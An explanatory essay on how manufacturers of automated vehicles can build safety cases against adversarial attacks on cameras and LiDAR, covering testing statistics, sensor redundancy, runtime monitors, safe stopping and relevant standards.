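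The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and randomly drawn from the conditions the vehicle will meet. TR 5469 likewise says that such statistics depend on the test data being similar enough to the data in use. Test drives in ordinary traffic can come fairly close to this if they cover the right roads and weather.

An attacker chooses conditions rather than drawing them at random. Suppose one sticker design in 100,000 hides the car. If the engineers try 3,000 random designs, they have a 97% chance of finding none that works. An attacker who can run a similar network on a computer could try 300,000 random designs and would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. A search that uses the result of each attempt to choose the next usually needs far fewer attempts. The attacker then uses the successful design every time, so the miss rate on that stretch of road could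 be close to 100%, even though the engineers ran their 3,000 trials correctly.

More random trials would strengthen the safety case only slowly. The 24029-3 draft calls statistical approaches of this kind "not sound", meaning that they can find failures but cannot guarantee that there are none. Certified bounds give that guarantee, but only for changes much smaller than a typical sticker.

The manufacturer could instead treat each attacking team as one trial. If 59 independent teams all fail to hide the car, the manufacturer can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 5% of such teams would succeed. That claim is more relevant than one about random stickers. But few manufacturers would pay for 59 teams, and the result would apply only to attackers with similar skills, time and equipment.

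### Two sensors and one deceptive object

To show directly that a vehicle misses no more than one stopped car in a million, engineers would need about 3 million trials without a failure. Using two independent sensors might reduce the testing needed, because two sensors that each miss the car once in 1,000 encounters would both miss it only once in a million. This helps only if the vehicle brakes when either sensor reports the car. If both sensors have to agree, the vehicle fails to brake about twice in 1,000 encounters.

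Now suppose that a deceptive object is present in one encounter in 100,000 and defeats both sensors half the time. It adds

1/100,000 × 1/2 = 5/1,000,000

The total is about six joint misses in a million encounters, and the attack causes five of them. Making each sensor ten times more reliable in ordinary conditions would reduce the remaining one to 0.01, but the total would still be just over five.

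Weather can break the independence premise too. Suppose 1% of encounters happen in fog, where each sensor misses the car one time in 20. Even if the two sensors miss independently of each other in fog, fog alone causes 25 joint misses in a million encounters. Each sensor could still have an overall miss rate of one in 1,000. In this example, fog is a bigger problem than the attacker, so a manufacturer shouldn't spend its whole safety budget on defending against sticker attacks.

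However, engineers can measure how often fog occurs, while the figure of one deceptive object per 100,000 encounters is only an assumption. The average also doesn't show that an attack concentrates failures in one place. If 20 vehicles with the same software pass the object before someone removes it, about ten will fail to detect the stopped car. Fog can also affect several vehicles at once, but weather services forecast it, so a manufacturer can have its vehicles slow down or stay off the road.

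TR 5469 asks developers who rely on redundancy to show that their networks do not share a common cause of failure. It suggests using different development teams, training data, labeling rules, hardware and sensor types. These are sensible ways to reduce accidental errors that affect both networks, but the report warns that diversity among models does not always protect against adversarial attacks.

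The most useful evidence about attacks would come from testers who try to build one object that fools both sensors. Testing the camera with stickers and the LiDAR with laser pulses is much less informative, even if both tests go well. Li and colleagues' digital objects fooled both of their detectors more than half the time, so the "half the time" in the example is plausible for a simulated attack. How often a physical object would defeat both sensors of a production vehicle is unknown.

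### Would the vehicle notice?

A runtime monitor is software that checks perception while the vehicle is driving. TR 5469 describes monitors that check for unusual input data, impossible outputs or unusual activity inside the network. When a monitor raises an alarm, the vehicle can switch to a simpler backup system or restrict what the main system may do.

Confidence scores are a convenient signal because the network already produces them, and Abbaspour and colleagues use them in their example. But TR 5469 warns that networks often give wrong answers with high confidence, including on adversarial inputs. A sticker that makes the network confident that the road is empty would not trigger a low-confidence alarm.

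A monitor that compares the camera with the LiDAR misses an object that fools both, so the third and fourth premises can fail for the same reason. A manufacturer that counts redundancy and the monitor as separate layers of protection would overestimate the vehicle's safety.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes FAME, a monitor that checks an AI component against formally specified limits on its behavior, and presents it as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262. The monitor could make certification easier, because engineers can inspect a short list of explicit rules more easily than a neural network. But the rules have to refer to something the monitor can measure. For example, a rule that objects must not suddenly vanish can catch an attack that begins halfway through the approach to a stopped car, but not one that hides the car from the start.

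A monitor that doesn't depend on recognizing cars could cover some of those cases. It might brake for any large cluster of LiDAR points above the road, whatever class the network gives it. This should work against many stickers and oddly shaped objects, because they still reflect the laser. It won't work if false pulses remove the points, though a monitor could then look for the unusual noise that flooding a LiDAR produces. But the cluster check would also stop the vehicle for phantom obstacles, as Autoware's planner did in the mirror tests.

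False alarms limit how strongly the vehicle can react to a suspected attack. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary encounters. If one encounter in 100,000 involves an attack, the monitor raises about 1,100 false alarms for every attack it catches. A vehicle that braked hard at each alarm would probably cause more crashes than it prevented. It could reasonably slow down a little and check again, if the alarm came early enough for that to work.

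An assessor should ask for the monitor's detection rate, false-alarm rate and reaction time together, measured on attacks that also fool the main perception system, because catching attacks that the main system would have withstood anyway adds little safety.

### Can it stop safely?

For some machines, the safe reaction to a fault is to switch off the power. TR 5469 gives this as an example of a backup action, but it also says a monitor has to intervene while the system can still reach a safe state. If a vehicle is traveling at 100 km/h and the monitor needs one second to recognize an attack, the stopping distance rises from 78 to about 106 meters.

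Slowing down early makes the remaining sensors more useful. If radar can still reliably detect the stopped car at 40 meters, the vehicle can stop within that distance from about 69 km/h, given the delay and braking assumed in the highway example. A manufacturer could therefore set a speed limit for each level of sensor degradation and test whether the vehicle gets below it in time. The test results would be better evidence than a general statement that the vehicle "enters a safe state".

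The vehicle also needs somewhere to stop. To reach the shoulder, it has to detect lane markings, traffic and obstacles, possibly with the sensors under attack. If it stops in a highway lane instead, the drivers behind have to avoid it. The rear-end crashes in the MirrorGuard simulations happened at low speed, but a similar crash at highway speed could be fatal.

In Abbaspour and colleagues' example, the vehicle alerts the driver and slows down. A Level 4 vehicle can't rely on a driver, so its safety case needs tests of the complete maneuver, with other traffic present and the attack still active. A test that disconnects one sensor on an empty track doesn't show that the vehicle can find the shoulder while an attacker feeds that sensor plausible but false data.

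### Limiting the claim and keeping it current

A manufacturer can claim that a vehicle withstands attacks within stated limits, though it cannot show that the vehicle withstands every attack. It might claim, for example, that the vehicle avoids a stopped car if the attacker can place one object of up to a square meter near the road, cannot access the vehicle's software, has a month to prepare and spends no more than a stated amount. Testers can try to disprove such a claim. The "targeted attack feasibility" planned for ISO/SAE PAS 8475 could help record these limits.

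The limit on the attacks a safety case covers must be based on a realistic assessment of attackers, not on what the vehicle can withstand. If testers succeed by going beyond that limit, for example with a larger object or two months' work, the safety case should report this and explain why the manufacturer accepts the remaining risk. An assessor can then challenge that decision without guessing what the tests left out.

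Adding radar, a different LiDAR or independently trained software also strengthens the argument, as long as the attack tests cover the full combination of sensors and software. Each addition makes an attack harder, but a joint attack is still possible even against three kinds of sensor.

Monitoring vehicles in use can show when a premise of the safety case has become false. ISO/PAS 8800 has sections on field data, periodic re-evaluation of the argument, retraining and renewed approval. TR 5469 recommends using reported incidents to update the test scenarios. To learn from an incident in which perception missed a car, the manufacturer needs the sensor recordings, because the car would not appear in the object list.

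The 24029-3 draft calls for regular robustness checks with data that represent how the system is being used. These checks are a good way to notice new vehicle types or worn sensors. But attacks are presumably rare, so representative data may contain none, and a separate set of attack tests has to run alongside the checks.

An update can also undo earlier protection. TR 5469 explains that adding training data to reduce one risk can affect how the network handles others. If a manufacturer retrains its network to resist a newly published sticker attack, it should repeat the old attack tests and have testers search for new attacks on the updated network.

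### What robotaxi operators have published

*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) cites safety-case frameworks published in 2023 by Waymo, which runs robotaxis, and Aurora, which mainly develops driverless trucks. Waymo's framework groups hazards by whether they come from the vehicle's architecture, its driving behavior or its operation in service. Aurora's has five top-level claims, one of which covers foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events. Either framework could cover a deceptive object, but these broad categories don't show how thoroughly a company has tested for one.

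Neither company appears to have published results on how often its complete vehicle withstands attacks on its cameras and LiDAR, so outsiders can't compare the two on attack resilience. The companies may have good evidence in their internal safety cases, and they have a legitimate reason to keep details such as a working sticker design secret.

They could still publish the limits they set on the attacker, the distances and speeds they tested, and the number of attempts and collisions with and without the attack. An independent assessor could check the confidential data behind those figures. This would let the public compare results without showing attackers how to carry out the attack.
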